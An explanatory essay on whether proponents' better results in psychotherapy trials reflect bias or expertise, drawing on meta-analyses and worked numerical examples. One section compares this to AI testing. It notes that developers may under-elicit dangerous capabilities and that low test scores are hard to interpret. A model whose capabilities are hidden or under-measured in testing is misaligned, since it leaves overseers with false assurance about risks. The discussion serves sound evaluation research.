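# Allegiance versus expertise as explanations for proponents' better results

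## Why proponents' better results need explaining

Researcher allegiance is a researcher's belief that one of the treatments under study is superior. The idea comes from research on psychotherapy, where trials often compare two talking therapies, and the people who run a trial may have invented, taught or publicly recommended one of them. McLeod's *Taking allegiance seriously* reports that meta-analyses, which pool many trials, have found that results tend to favour the treatment the researcher believed in beforehand. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (2013), by Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, found a moderate link across 30 meta-analyses, according to the Society of Clinical Psychology's note on the paper, *The Problem of Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Research*.

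One explanation is that proponents, knowingly or not, bias the trial or the report of it in their method's favour. The rival expertise explanation is that proponents get better results because they implement their method more skilfully, as one might expect of the people who devised it. Which is right matters to readers of the trial, because the two explanations call for opposite treatment of the results. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) report in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* that many investigators want to adjust results for allegiance, while others think that therapists in these trials really did deliver the favoured treatment better and that an adjustment would lead to false conclusions. Readers face a similar problem when developers of AI models test their own products, with the added complication that a developer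 sometimes has reason to hope for a low score.

### Trials, comparison arms and effect sizes

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. With enough patients, this spreads severe and mild cases about evenly between the groups, so a sizeable difference at the end probably comes from something that happened after assignment. One group receives the treatment of interest, and the other, called the comparison arm, receives a rival treatment or a control condition. When a trial tests whether psychotherapy helps at all, patients in the comparison arm can stay on a waiting list, as in an example from Wampold (2013). But a trial of whether therapy A beats therapy B needs therapists to deliver B, and they may well work for people who believe in A.

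The effect size is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, usually measured in standard deviations. Suppose patients' scores on a symptom scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the treated group ends up 4 points better on average than the comparison group. The effect size is then 0.4. Because this unit is the same for every questionnaire, researchers can use meta-analysis to average effect sizes over many trials and check whether trials with some feature, such as an author who invented the therapy, show larger effects than trials without it. Wampold recounts that hundreds of trials by the mid-1970s had not ended the argument over whether psychotherapy works, and in 1977 Smith and Glass published one of the first meta-analyses in any field, which found strong evidence that it does.

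The choice of comparison arm can change how effective a therapy appears. *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Maddox and Berle, 2024) covers a structured treatment that Resick, an American psychologist, began to develop in the late 1980s. Across 20 trials, Maddox and Berle put its effect size at 0.40. When they left out the three trials whose comparison arm received no active treatment, the figure fell to 0.25. The therapy was the same in both calculations, but the comparison was stronger in the second. A researcher who chooses the comparison and trains the therapists on both sides therefore has considerable influence over the result before the trial begins.

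Drug trials have a partial defence against this. In a double-blind trial, neither the patient nor the doctor knows who has the drug and who has the placebo, so the doctor cannot favour one group. Psychotherapy trials cannot use that design, as Dragioti and colleagues note. A therapist has to know which therapy she is giving, and she brings any enthusiasm and skill she has for it to the same sessions. This is a large part of why the two are so hard to separate afterwards.

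### From Luborsky's suggestion to Hollon's definition

Maddox and Berle trace the idea to Luborsky, who suggested in 1975 that a researcher's prior belief could inadvertently distort the apparent effects of therapies. In *Comparative Studies of Psychotherapies*, Luborsky, Singer and Luborsky (1975) counted the outcomes of all the reasonably controlled comparisons they could find. Most comparisons between psychotherapies showed no significant difference in the proportion of patients who improved, a pattern they named the "tie score effect". If therapies usually produce similar results, it is odd for one to outperform others repeatedly in its inventor's trials but not in anyone else's, and the difference needs explaining.

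Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, found allegiance strongly associated with outcomes in 29 treatment comparisons and warned that it could distort comparative results. In a commentary in the same journal issue, *What is the investigator allegiance effect*, Thase (1999) disagreed, arguing that allegiance is most likely a proxy for the team's expertise with the new therapy and for the lower credibility and integrity of the comparison treatment.

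Hollon, also in 1999, went further and included expertise in the definition. As Maddox and Berle report it, he described allegiance as an expression of both interest and expertise in one treatment and of neither in the alternative. This fits many research teams, but it makes it hard to test whether expertise explains the better results, because a team without the expertise would not count as allegiant. *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (Leykin and DeRubeis, 2009) avoids this problem with a narrower definition. It defines allegiance as "a belief in the superiority of a treatment", usually together with a belief in the theory of why that treatment works. Researchers can then treat belief and skill as separate variables and ask what each contributes.

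### Measuring a belief

Researchers rarely declare their allegiance in print. Maddox and Berle cite a survey in which Dragioti and colleagues judged 793 of 1,198 trials to be allegiant, and very little of this was disclosure by the researchers themselves. So other people have to infer it, and Leykin and DeRubeis used four methods:

- reading the published paper for signs of a preference, which goes by the name of reprint analysis;
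- reading the author's earlier publications;
- asking colleagues who know the author;
- asking the author.

Reprint analysis is the cheapest and has become the standard. Coders read the introduction and methods of a paper and award points. Maddox and Berle used a seven-item scale that Yulish and colleagues devised in 2017, and applied it separately to each treatment in a trial:

| Points | What the coder looks for |
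|---|---|
| +1 | An author developed the treatment or advocates it |
| +1 | The item above holds, and the authors also supervised the therapists or served as therapists, or the therapists had extensive training in the treatment |
| +1 | Therapists had more supervision or training than those giving the other treatment |
| +1 | Patients had more face-to-face time than those receiving the other treatment |
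| −1 | The supervisor is not a recognised expert in the treatment |
| −1 | The researchers changed the treatment manual in a way that should weaken the treatment |
| −1 | The trial forbade therapists to respond as a reasonable therapist would, to the treatment's detriment |

The coder then subtracts one treatment's score from the other's. "Advocates" covers fairly mild remarks. In a trial of adaptive disclosure therapy, for instance, Maddox and Berle counted a sentence saying that patients in an earlier open trial had tolerated the therapy well and that their symptoms had fallen a good deal. Across their 20 trials, cognitive processing therapy averaged 1.60 points and the comparison conditions 0.55. They found no significant association between the difference in scores and the size of the therapy's advantage.

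Only the first of the scale's seven rows is about what the authors think or have invested. The rest are largely about the training, time and care that each treatment received. A team that trains its own therapists thoroughly earns allegiance points for it, and in Maddox and Berle's sample most of the positive points came from authorship, supervision and training. Similarly, Dragioti and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5 that gave the top mark to researchers who had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, added up the allegiance of the researchers, therapists, trainers and supervisors, although they rated the quality of treatment separately. A correlation between scores like these and patients' outcomes is roughly what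 one would expect under either the bias explanation or the expertise explanation.

Leykin and DeRubeis pointed out another weakness of reprint analysis. Researchers usually write the paper after seeing the results, so an enthusiastic introduction may reflect a conviction that the trial itself produced. The coder would then mistake an effect of the results for their cause. In 1985, Berman and colleagues tested this by comparing signs of allegiance in researchers' current and previous papers, and found no significant difference. This suggests that the current trial's results did not produce the allegiance, but the researchers may have first acquired it years earlier by watching the therapy succeed.

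Maddox and Berle doubt that interviews can identify allegiance reliably, since an author may be unaware of a bias or reluctant to admit it, and a colleague may be no more reliable. Luborsky and colleagues used self-ratings and colleagues' ratings alongside reprint analysis. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately with each other, but each of the three measures correlated with outcomes. Agreement between two coders of the same paper is much better. The two coders for Dragioti and colleagues, for example, agreed on 216 of 240 trials. But this shows only that they applied the same rules in the same way. Coders can agree that an author trained the therapists without knowing whether she believed in the treatment or was merely good at it.

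### An association, an error and a skill

This literature tends to use the word "allegiance" for three different ideas. The allegiance effect is the observed association between researcher allegiance and better results for the favoured treatment, whatever its cause. Allegiance bias is the part of that association that makes the reported result wrong. Expertise is a possible, and potentially legitimate, cause of the association. Someone can accept that the effect exists and still deny that much of it is bias.

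Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, object to the term "allegiance effect". They were commenting on a study by Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, who had reported such an effect in research on actuarial risk tools, the scoring schemes that estimate how likely an offender is to offend again. Lilienfeld and Jones argue that the term implies somebody has already shown that test developers favour their "pet measures", when the study had found "a phenomenon in need of explanation". They suggest "investigator effect" as a more neutral label. Developers might suppress disappointing results or make convenient choices in the analysis. They might also know their instrument better, score people's responses more accurately, and take more trouble to keep the raters consistent. Lilienfeld and Jones even suggest that wanting a good result could motivate the extra rigour, so a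 developer could be both partial and careful.

Manea and colleagues (2017), in *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?*, compared studies of a depression questionnaire by teams connected to its developers with studies by independent teams. The independent teams found lower sensitivity, meaning that the questionnaire identified a smaller share of the people who were depressed, but its accuracy for people without depression was similar. Allegiance could explain this difference, but so could better methods. In one of the two sets of studies examined, the developer-linked teams were also more likely to use an appropriate translation and to give the questionnaire and the reference test within two weeks of each other. Because depression comes and goes, a long gap between the tests will make a sound questionnaire look worse than it is. Some of the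 developers' advantage may therefore have come from doing the study properly, though the association alone can't show how much.

Berman and Reich (2010), in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, likewise caution that allegiance is a potential confound and that researchers should not mistake it for a proved cause. A confound is a factor that varies along with the one of interest, so either could be producing the result. A third possible explanation, besides bias and skill, is that researchers come to favour a treatment because it works better. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) set this true-efficacy explanation against the bias hypothesis in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*

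The strength of the evidence also depends on the claim it is meant to support. Suppose the inventor of therapy A delivers it superbly and has novices deliver therapy B. Her patients get better, so the trial is good evidence of what A can achieve in expert hands. It is poor evidence that A is a better therapy than B, because the therapists delivering B were less skilled. Readers who assume the comparison was fair can therefore be misled even when the inventor's expertise is genuine.

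Independent replication is the usual remedy, and Chambless and Hollon (1998), in *Defining Empirically Supported Therapies*, stress its importance before a treatment's efficacy is regarded as established. Confirmation by an independent team supports the treatment whichever explanation is right, but a weaker result is ambiguous, because the new team may have removed the inventor's bias or may lack the inventor's skill.

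### The counterpart in AI testing

Tests of AI models depend on the tester's skill in a similar way. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Much of this work goes into the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model asked to fix a fault in a large program may fail if it can only read the question and write one answer, but succeed if the harness lets it open the files, run the code, read the error messages and try again. A test score is therefore normally a lower bound on the model's capability. A success shows that the model has the ability, provided it had not seen the answers beforehand and the marking was sound, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not find a way to bring it out. Under-elicitation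 is testing that leaves the score below what the model could reach with reasonable effort. The developer, who built the model and has worked with it for months, may be best placed to avoid this, much as the inventor of a therapy may be its best practitioner.

However, an AI developer's motives sometimes differ from those of a therapy's proponent. The proponent wants a high score, and so does the developer when the skill being tested is a useful one that customers will pay for. Expertise and self-interest both raise the score in these cases, so an outsider cannot easily tell which is responsible for a high one. With a dangerous skill, such as helping someone to make a weapon, the developer may prefer a low score, because a high one can bring costly safeguards or delay a release. Expertise would then raise the score while self-interest would lower it. A developer's report that its own model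 is dangerous is more believable because it goes against the developer's interest. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or a capable developer may not have tried very hard to find it. An outside evaluator, a person or body that tests an AI model it did not develop, may have less reason to test the model leniently but usually also knows less about how to get its best performance.

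## What the expertise explanation claims and predicts

According to the expertise explanation, patients do better in trials run by a therapy's inventors because the inventors have spent years practising it, teaching it and learning where beginners go wrong. *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou, 2015) credits Hollon, and Weisz and colleagues, with the view that the allegiance effect reflects true differences between psychotherapies, boosted by clinical and research expertise. It cites Leykin and DeRubeis for the related point that an allegiance effect is not in itself bias. Criminologists have found the same pattern in trials of crime-prevention programmes, and call the expertise explanation the "high fidelity view".

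### How skill could produce the effect

Proponents can improve the delivery of their therapy at several stages. They can train the therapists more thoroughly, because they know which steps newcomers tend to misunderstand. They can recruit therapists who are keen to use the method. During the trial, they can listen to recordings of sessions and notice when a therapist has drifted from the method, which an outsider working from the manual might miss.

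Researchers measure the quality of delivery in two ways. Adherence is how much a therapist uses the prescribed techniques, and competence is how well she uses them. A therapist who works through every exercise in the manual while ignoring the patient's distress has high adherence and low competence. Researchers usually call the two together treatment integrity. In their study of 240 trials, Dragioti and colleagues suggest that allegiance may influence outcomes by changing adherence and competence, citing B. D. McLeod's *Understanding why therapy allegiance is linked to clinical outcomes* (2009).

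A therapist's enthusiasm is harder to classify than her training. An enthusiastic therapist may prepare more carefully, and her confidence may give patients hope. Her patients' improvement is real and accurately recorded, but it may owe little to the techniques in the manual. Shaw (1999), in *How to use the allegiance effect to maximize competence and therapeutic outcomes*, calls the influence of allegiance on outcomes the "Mecca effect". He argues that if "therapist-students" can reproduce it, the profession should use it as much as possible for patients' sake. Most of the literature instead treats allegiance as something to control.

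Skill can explain the allegiance effect only if it makes a fair difference to patients' outcomes, and the evidence that it does is limited. The D*Phase-study, the published protocol of a psychotherapy trial, cites a meta-analysis across a wide range of mental disorders in which adherence and competence generally had no significant effect on outcome. Studies of depression did find a modest effect of competence. These findings may understate the value of expertise, because researchers tend to select and supervise the therapists in their trials. If all the therapists are fairly good, comparing them reveals little about the gap between an expert and a novice. Still, proponents who attribute their whole advantage to skill should report some measurement of it.

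### How bias could produce it

A researcher can favour a therapy by choosing a weak treatment to compare it with. Thase notes that early trials of a new therapy commonly use "pseudotherapies or nonspecific comparators", such as supportive conversation with no technique that the therapists providing it would expect to work. In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), Munder, Gerger and colleagues found evidence that allegiance affects outcomes through differences in how well the two treatments are conceived.

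Even a sound rival treatment can be delivered poorly. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, a review of trials for borderline personality disorder, raises the possibility that a researcher's enthusiasm leads to differences in therapists' commitment and in how well the treatments are implemented. Some trials try to prevent this with a crossed-therapist design, in which the same therapists deliver both treatments. This keeps the therapists' general ability the same in both arms, but if the researcher has picked therapists who share her preference, they may put more effort into the preferred treatment and may have had more practice at it.

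Bias can also enter after the data are collected. Lilienfeld and Jones describe how this happens in studies of psychological tests, and the same applies to trials of therapies. An analyst has to decide whether to exclude extreme scores, how to fill in missing data, and whether to report men and women separately. There is often no clearly correct choice, and someone who hopes for a certain result may lean towards it in good faith. A researcher is also more likely to go back to the raw data and check whether somebody coded a questionnaire item backwards when a result is disappointing than when it is welcome, so over time she corrects more of the mistakes that hurt the therapy she favours than of those that help it.

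Researchers may also leave results out. Lilienfeld and Jones cite work by Chan and Altman, who found in 2005 that about 20 per cent of the outcome measures in medical trials went unreported, and that the unreported ones were about twice as likely to be non-significant as significant. Among researchers who insisted they had reported everything, 32 per cent had mentioned at least one measure in the methods section without giving a result for it. Some whole studies are never published. Published studies show effects roughly a third larger than unpublished ones, but Lilienfeld and Jones point out that only part of this gap is relevant to allegiance. Journals that reject negative findings would presumably reject them from anyone, so the relevant part comes from proponents who choose not to submit their failures.

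The true-efficacy explanation, that researchers favour a therapy because it works better, requires neither bias nor unusual skill. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou's summary of the expertise view combines this explanation with skill by referring to true differences that expertise boosts. The two can be distinguished when equally skilled therapists deliver both therapies, because a truly better therapy should still produce better results, whereas an advantage that comes from expertise should disappear.

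### Skill in one arm only

Bias and expertise overlap. When therapists delivering the favoured treatment have more training than those in the comparison arm, the difference appears in the literature both as a source of bias and as a legitimate reason for better results. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) include impairments in treatment implementation among 13 biases that can stop findings from replicating. It is therefore a mistake to treat evidence that the proponents were skilled as evidence that they were not biased, or the reverse.

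In a hypothetical case, therapies A and B are equally good. Compared with no treatment, each has an effect size of 0.60 when experts deliver it and 0.40 when therapists with ordinary training do. A's proponents run a trial in which they deliver A expertly and B ordinarily, because they have no special experience of B. This puts A ahead by 0.20. A few of their choices in the analysis also happen to favour A and add another 0.05, so they report that A beats B by 0.25 when the true difference is zero. B's proponents run their own trial, with their own experts and with choices in the analysis that happen to favour B, and find that B beats A by 0.25.

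Changing who delivers the therapies and who analyses the data gives these results:

| Arrangement | A's effect | B's effect | Added to A by the analysis | Reported advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's proponents do everything | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| B's proponents do everything | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| A's proponents deliver both therapies but fix a neutral analysis in advance | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
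| Each therapy has its own experts, but A's proponents do the analysis | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary therapists deliver both, and outsiders do the analysis | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

In the trial by A's proponents, 0.20 of the false difference of 0.25 comes from skill. That part involved no dishonesty, and the skill benefited the patients who received A. Requiring researchers to fix the analysis in advance, a common remedy for bias, would remove only a fifth of the error.

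Adding more trials does not help if proponents of the same therapy run most of them. If A's proponents run nine trials of equal size and B's proponents run one, the average advantage for A is 0.20. A meta-analyst could report this advantage with high statistical confidence even though neither therapy is better.

The expertise explanation does support the claim that A can achieve an effect of 0.60 when experts deliver it. Testing that claim requires a third group of patients who receive no treatment, because a trial with only A and B measures only the difference between them. With such a group, A's proponents would report an effect of 0.65, of which 0.60 is real. Allegiance bias is therefore 0.05 for the claim about what A can achieve, but the full 0.25 for the claim that A beats B.

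The example also shows that whether it is an error to adjust for allegiance depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a statistician estimates the allegiance effect at 0.25 and subtracts it from A's reported 0.65. The result, 0.40, is much too low for A's effect when experts use it, as opponents of adjustment would expect, but it happens to be exactly right for A's effect when ordinary practitioners use it.

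In the dissertation *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, Zimmerman (2021) identified 19 pairs of randomised trials in which researchers with opposing allegiances had compared the same psychotherapies for the same disorder. His main outcome was each trial's conclusion about which therapy worked better. The pattern suggested allegiance bias in 10 of the 19 pairs, including five of the seven he considered strong matches. True differences in efficacy seemed to best explain a minority of the pairs.

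If each camp finds its own therapy better, it is hard to explain both results by saying that researchers back the better therapy. But this pattern would appear whether researchers shaded the analysis or knew their own treatment best, so Zimmerman's pairs cannot separate biased reporting from one-sided skill. Such a reversal could also occur if one therapy were truly better. If A were better by 0.10 at both levels of skill, A's proponents in the example would report an advantage of 0.35 for A, and B's proponents would report an advantage of 0.15 for B.

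### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations do predict different results for some other comparisons. The table shows what each would predict if it alone explained proponents' better results, which may not be the case in practice.

| Test | If skill explains the effect | If bias explains it | If the favoured therapy really is better | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
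| Compare trials with equal measured adherence and competence | The effect disappears | Whatever comes from a weak rival, the analysis or unpublished failures remains | The better therapy stays ahead | How much a therapy loses in less skilled hands |
| Give each arm its own experts | The effect disappears | It shrinks if the rival was weak or badly delivered, and otherwise remains | The better therapy stays ahead | Which therapy is better in the best hands |
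| Improve the study's methods | Little changes, unless the improvements include equal training | The effect shrinks | The better therapy stays ahead | The same question as before, more accurately |
| Have trained outsiders run the trial | They match the originators once they are as skilled | Their results are weaker, however skilled they are | They match the originators | Whether others can reach the best-hands result, or what ordinary hands achieve if the training was ordinary |
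| Have opposing teams compare the same two therapies | Each team's favourite wins | Each team's favourite wins | The same therapy wins both times | How far the result depends on who runs the trial |

Measuring skill seems to be the most direct test, but the results can be hard to interpret. Dragioti and colleagues calculated a relative odds ratio, which is above 1 when allegiant trials show larger benefits than other trials. It was 1.54 among trials that had not assessed treatment integrity and 0.99 among those that had. A supporter of the expertise explanation could argue that the proponents' advantage disappears once everyone delivers the therapy properly. Dragioti and colleagues grant that allegiance may work through adherence and competence, but they still conclude that it may act as a systematic bias when nobody has checked integrity.

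The finding is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which give the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.62 to 1.56 with the check and from 1.01 to 2.35 without it, so they overlap a good deal. Assessing integrity also does not show that it was equal, and a team that assesses it may be more careful in other ways. Because Dragioti and colleagues left out direct comparisons between psychotherapies, their result concerns how well therapists delivered one treatment and cannot show whether therapists delivered a rival therapy less skilfully.

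Schünemann and colleagues call a trial "allegiance-controlled" when proponents of each treatment plan and supervise their own arm. Thase's version of the expertise explanation predicts no allegiance effect in such a trial if the rival treatment is credible and its therapists are rigorous and professional. In *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011) report a binge-eating trial by investigators with different allegiances in which the treatments' relative results did not differ between sites. But this kind of trial gives B a team that is both skilled and unwilling to deliver a feeble version of it. If A's advantage disappears, we still don't know which of these made the difference.

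Munder, Gerger and colleagues found a stronger association between allegiance and outcome in trials with weaker methods, as the bias explanation predicts. This test has a similar weakness, because their measure of good methods included how evenly the trial had balanced the ingredients of the two treatments. Methods that affect only the recording and analysis of results would give a cleaner test. For example, Thase recommends, as a safeguard, assessors who do not know which therapy a patient received. Using them does not change how skilled the therapists are, so if the allegiance effect shrinks when they score the outcomes, skill is unlikely to be the reason.

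Results from trained outsiders would be persuasive if someone set the standard of training beforehand. Otherwise a proponent can blame every failed replication on the new team's lack of skill and treat every success as proof of its skill, so no result would count against the expertise explanation. Proponents can avoid this by stating in advance what level of adherence and competence would satisfy them, and by having someone else score the session recordings before anyone sees the outcomes.

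Real outsiders can be hard to find. Dragioti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trials they classed as non-allegiant may have had authors who were former trainees, students or colleagues of a proponent. Such people could be as skilled as the originator and also share the originator's beliefs, since years of training in a therapy tend to produce both. Dragioti and colleagues expect that counting any such trials as non-allegiant made the allegiance effect look smaller than it is.

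Thase also predicts that allegiance effects will be largest early in a therapy's history, when the treatments it is compared with are usually weak. Expertise in the therapy should also be scarce outside the inventor's circle at that stage and spread later. Dragioti and colleagues cite a study by Gaffan and colleagues, which found that the allegiance effect in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy declined over time. This fits the expertise explanation, but trial methods may have improved over the same years, in which case the bias explanation would predict a decline too.

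*Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences* reports a substantial association between allegiance and outcome where the true-efficacy explanation predicted none. Proponents' good judgement is therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect, though it may account for some of it.

### The best hands and ordinary hands

Much of the argument over expertise comes from people asking different questions about the same trial. Some ask how well a therapy can work when experts deliver it, while others ask how well it works when delivered by the therapists most patients will see. Chambless and Hollon recommend giving the greatest weight to efficacy trials, which test a treatment under controlled conditions, and following them with research on effectiveness in clinical settings and with various populations. A proponent's trial belongs at the start of that sequence, and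 its result is most useful as an estimate of how well the therapy can work.

A patient who can attend the inventor's own clinic may reasonably care most about how well a therapy works when the most skilled therapists deliver it, but a health service that employs thousands of therapists should mostly care about the results ordinary therapists get. In the example above, the service should expect about 0.40 from either therapy, and much better training might add up to 0.20. The resulting 0.60 is the most that training could achieve, and a poor forecast of what will happen if the service buys the manual and a two-day course.

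The answers to the two questions can also differ on which therapy is better. Suppose therapy A has an effect of 0.70 when experts deliver it and 0.30 when ordinary therapists do, perhaps because it depends on delicate timing. Therapy B is simpler, and its effects are 0.50 and 0.45. A is then better by 0.20 among experts but worse by 0.15 among ordinary therapists, so A's inventor and an independent evaluator could report opposite results without either making an error. A claim that one therapy is better than another is incomplete unless it specifies how skilled the therapists were on both sides.

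Published trials often don't show how well a treatment works when people without its proponents' expertise deliver it. Of the 41 reviews that Dragioti and colleagues judged eligible, nine contained only allegiant trials, so there were no independent results to compare with the proponents'. Trial reports rarely address this problem. In their survey of disclosure, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou found only one allegiant trial that had controlled for the effect of allegiance.

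## Meta-analyses of allegiance in psychotherapy trials

### The size of the association

The most quoted estimate of the allegiance effect comes from a 1999 review by Luborsky and colleagues. Eight earlier reviews had tended to find that treatments did better when the researcher favoured them, and Luborsky and colleagues found the same in a new set of 29 comparisons. Their three measures of allegiance combined explained 69 per cent of the variance in outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83. With a correlation that strong, about 81 per cent of the comparisons in the half of the sample with stronger allegiance should also fall in the half with better outcomes for the favoured treatment, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

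The 69 per cent is a share of the variance between comparisons. The favoured treatment does much better in some trials, slightly better in others and sometimes worse, and the figure measures how well allegiance predicts these differences. It does not measure how well allegiance predicts which patients recover. Later writers have not always made this clear. Leichsenring and colleagues, for example, describe it as a share of the variance in outcomes in psychotherapy research, which a reader could easily take to mean that the researcher's opinions matter more to a patient than the treatment does.

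Ten years after the review, the editorial *allegiance revisited* noted that the extent of allegiance effects was in dispute. Maddox and Berle, citing Leykin and DeRubeis, warn that pooling very different treatments can obscure the biases it is meant to reveal, and 29 comparisons is a small number for such a mixed set. The measures of allegiance are also open to question. Leykin and DeRubeis worried that researchers write their papers after seeing the results, and the same worry applies to self-ratings and colleagues' ratings collected after a trial has finished. A researcher whose therapy did better has a new reason to believe in it, and her colleagues probably know the result when they rate her.

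In 2013 Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses, allowing for trials that appeared in more than one, and found a mean correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome. Their p value of .002 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.41. The mean correlation corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variance, a tenth of the earlier figure. At that level, about 58 per cent of the more allegiant half would have the better outcomes, instead of 81 per cent.

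Chance in a small sample does not seem enough to explain the gap. By a rough calculation that allows for sampling error, the true figure behind the 69 per cent could be anywhere from about 45 to 84 per cent, still far above 7. Better measurement of allegiance by Luborsky's team is not an obvious explanation either, because Munder and colleagues found much the same association however the meta-analysts had assessed allegiance. The age of the trials may matter. Maddox and Berle describe a 1995 re-analysis of studies of cognitive therapy for depression, in which Gaffan and colleagues could predict half the variation in outcomes from allegiance in studies from before 1987 but found no strong effect in later ones.

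The share of variance that allegiance explains is also an unstable measure of how much it matters. In the meta-analysis of humanistic therapy by Schünemann and colleagues, allegiance shifted the difference between treatments by nearly the same amount at the end of treatment (0.18 standard deviations) and at follow-up (0.21). But it explained 7 per cent of the variation between studies at the end of treatment and 71 per cent at follow-up, presumably because there was less other variation at follow-up. Dragioti and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of treatments for childhood disorders by Miller and colleagues in which allegiance explained 100 per cent. Such a percentage can be high because allegiance matters a great deal or because little else varies between the studies.

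Meta-analysts have allegiances too. In their overview, Munder and colleagues found that the association depended on whether the meta-analysts believed in allegiance bias. According to the blog post *allegiance effects* (2016), those who did were more likely to find it. They may have coded the trials generously. They may also have been better at recognising allegiance, so it is unclear whether bias or expertise explains their results, just as it is for proponents. Munder and Gerger co-wrote this overview and the 2011 and 2012 meta-analyses that bear most directly on what causes the association.

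### Allegiant and non-allegiant trials of the same therapy

Dragioti and colleagues avoided some of the problems of mixed samples by comparing allegiant trials with the other trials in the same Cochrane review, which kept the therapy and the disorder roughly constant. The 30 reviews contained 240 trials of psychotherapy against controls such as a waiting list or usual care. Across all the reviews, the relative odds ratio was 1.31 in favour of the allegiant trials (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). This is about 0.15 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.28) on the conversion that the team used to combine its data. The allegiant trials reported larger benefits in 18 reviews, and the difference was statistically significant in four of them. The non-allegiant trials reported larger benefits in the other 12, significantly so in two.

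The effect was largest, with a ratio of 2.39, when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. When authors had a weaker connection, such as advocating the therapy or training the therapists without having developed it, the ratio was 0.64 (interval 0.31 to 1.30). If good training were enough to produce the effect, one might expect some advantage in this group too. But the group also included authors who had only described one treatment more fully than the other, and a developer probably trains people better than someone who learned the therapy second-hand.

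Allegiance also made no apparent difference in trials of "bona fide" therapies, meaning roughly serious treatments based on psychological principles and delivered by trained therapists. The ratio was 0.94 for these therapies and 2.51 for the others. Both estimates are imprecise, but they fit the same team's finding that the allegiance effect was absent from trials that had assessed treatment integrity. Perhaps an advocate's enthusiasm, skill or generous reporting can add most when a treatment's content is loosely specified.

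### Weaker methods and weaker rivals

*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* covers 79 comparisons of psychotherapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Its measure of quality took in six features of a trial:

- how evenly the trial balanced the ingredients common to most therapies;
- how evenly it balanced the specific techniques;
- how well conceived the treatments were;
- how many patients each therapist had;
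- whether patients were assigned at random;
- how the trial assessed outcomes.

Allegiance predicted outcomes more strongly in trials that scored poorly. Differences in the conceptual quality of the two treatments also mediated the association. These results are consistent with researchers comparing the treatment they favour with a poorly conceived alternative, and the favoured treatment doing better because the alternative was weak.

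Skill in delivering A would not explain this part of the association, since a treatment without a sensible rationale lacks one no matter who delivers it. Whether this part amounts to bias depends on the claim being made. If a researcher compares A with sympathetic conversation to find out whether A's techniques add anything, her result can be a sound answer to that question. It becomes misleading when she or her readers treat it as evidence that A is better than a serious rival.

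Allegiance and the quality of the rival treatment are also hard to measure separately from published papers. Someone who favours treatment A is likely to describe it at length and treatment B in a few lines. A coder may then record both strong allegiance to A and a poorly conceived B, when the only certainty is that the author wrote more about A. Some allegiance scales even count a fuller description as a sign of allegiance. Part of the apparent link between allegiance and a weak rival treatment could therefore come from how the papers were written.

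Dragioti and colleagues did not find the effect concentrated in weaker trials. They rated quality by how the trial assigned patients, whether it concealed the assignments, whether assessors knew them and how it handled missing data. These features have little to do with therapists' skill, so they test for bias more cleanly than the balance of ingredients does. The relative odds ratio was 1.54 (interval 0.87 to 2.74) in the high-quality trials and 0.53 (0.18 to 1.58) in the low-quality ones. This is the reverse of what the bias explanation predicts, but the intervals are too wide to give the reversal much weight. The results still don't support the idea that careless assignment or unblinded assessment produces most of the effect. A badly chosen or badly delivered rival treatment could still explain the effect in other comparisons, but most of these used something like a waiting list as the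 control.

### Comparing therapies assumed to be equal

Munder and colleagues tested the true-efficacy explanation in a 2012 meta-analysis limited to comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which they took to be equally effective. If the therapies are equal, a researcher cannot prefer one because it works better, and her preference should not predict the result. Across 29 comparisons from 20 studies, researchers' preferences explained 12 per cent of the variance in results, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35.

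The argument assumes that the therapies are equally effective. Two families of treatment can have the same average effect even though one is better in particular pairings, and researchers might know which. The relative effects differed little from trial to trial, which supports the assumption but also means that the 12 per cent is a share of a small amount of variation.

The design doesn't rule out skill as an explanation, because A's proponents may still deliver A more expertly than B. Munder and colleagues concluded that allegiance should count as a cause and as a threat to the validity of comparative studies. The threat exists under either explanation, but the finding doesn't show whether it comes from the researcher's belief or from the experience that usually accompanies that belief.

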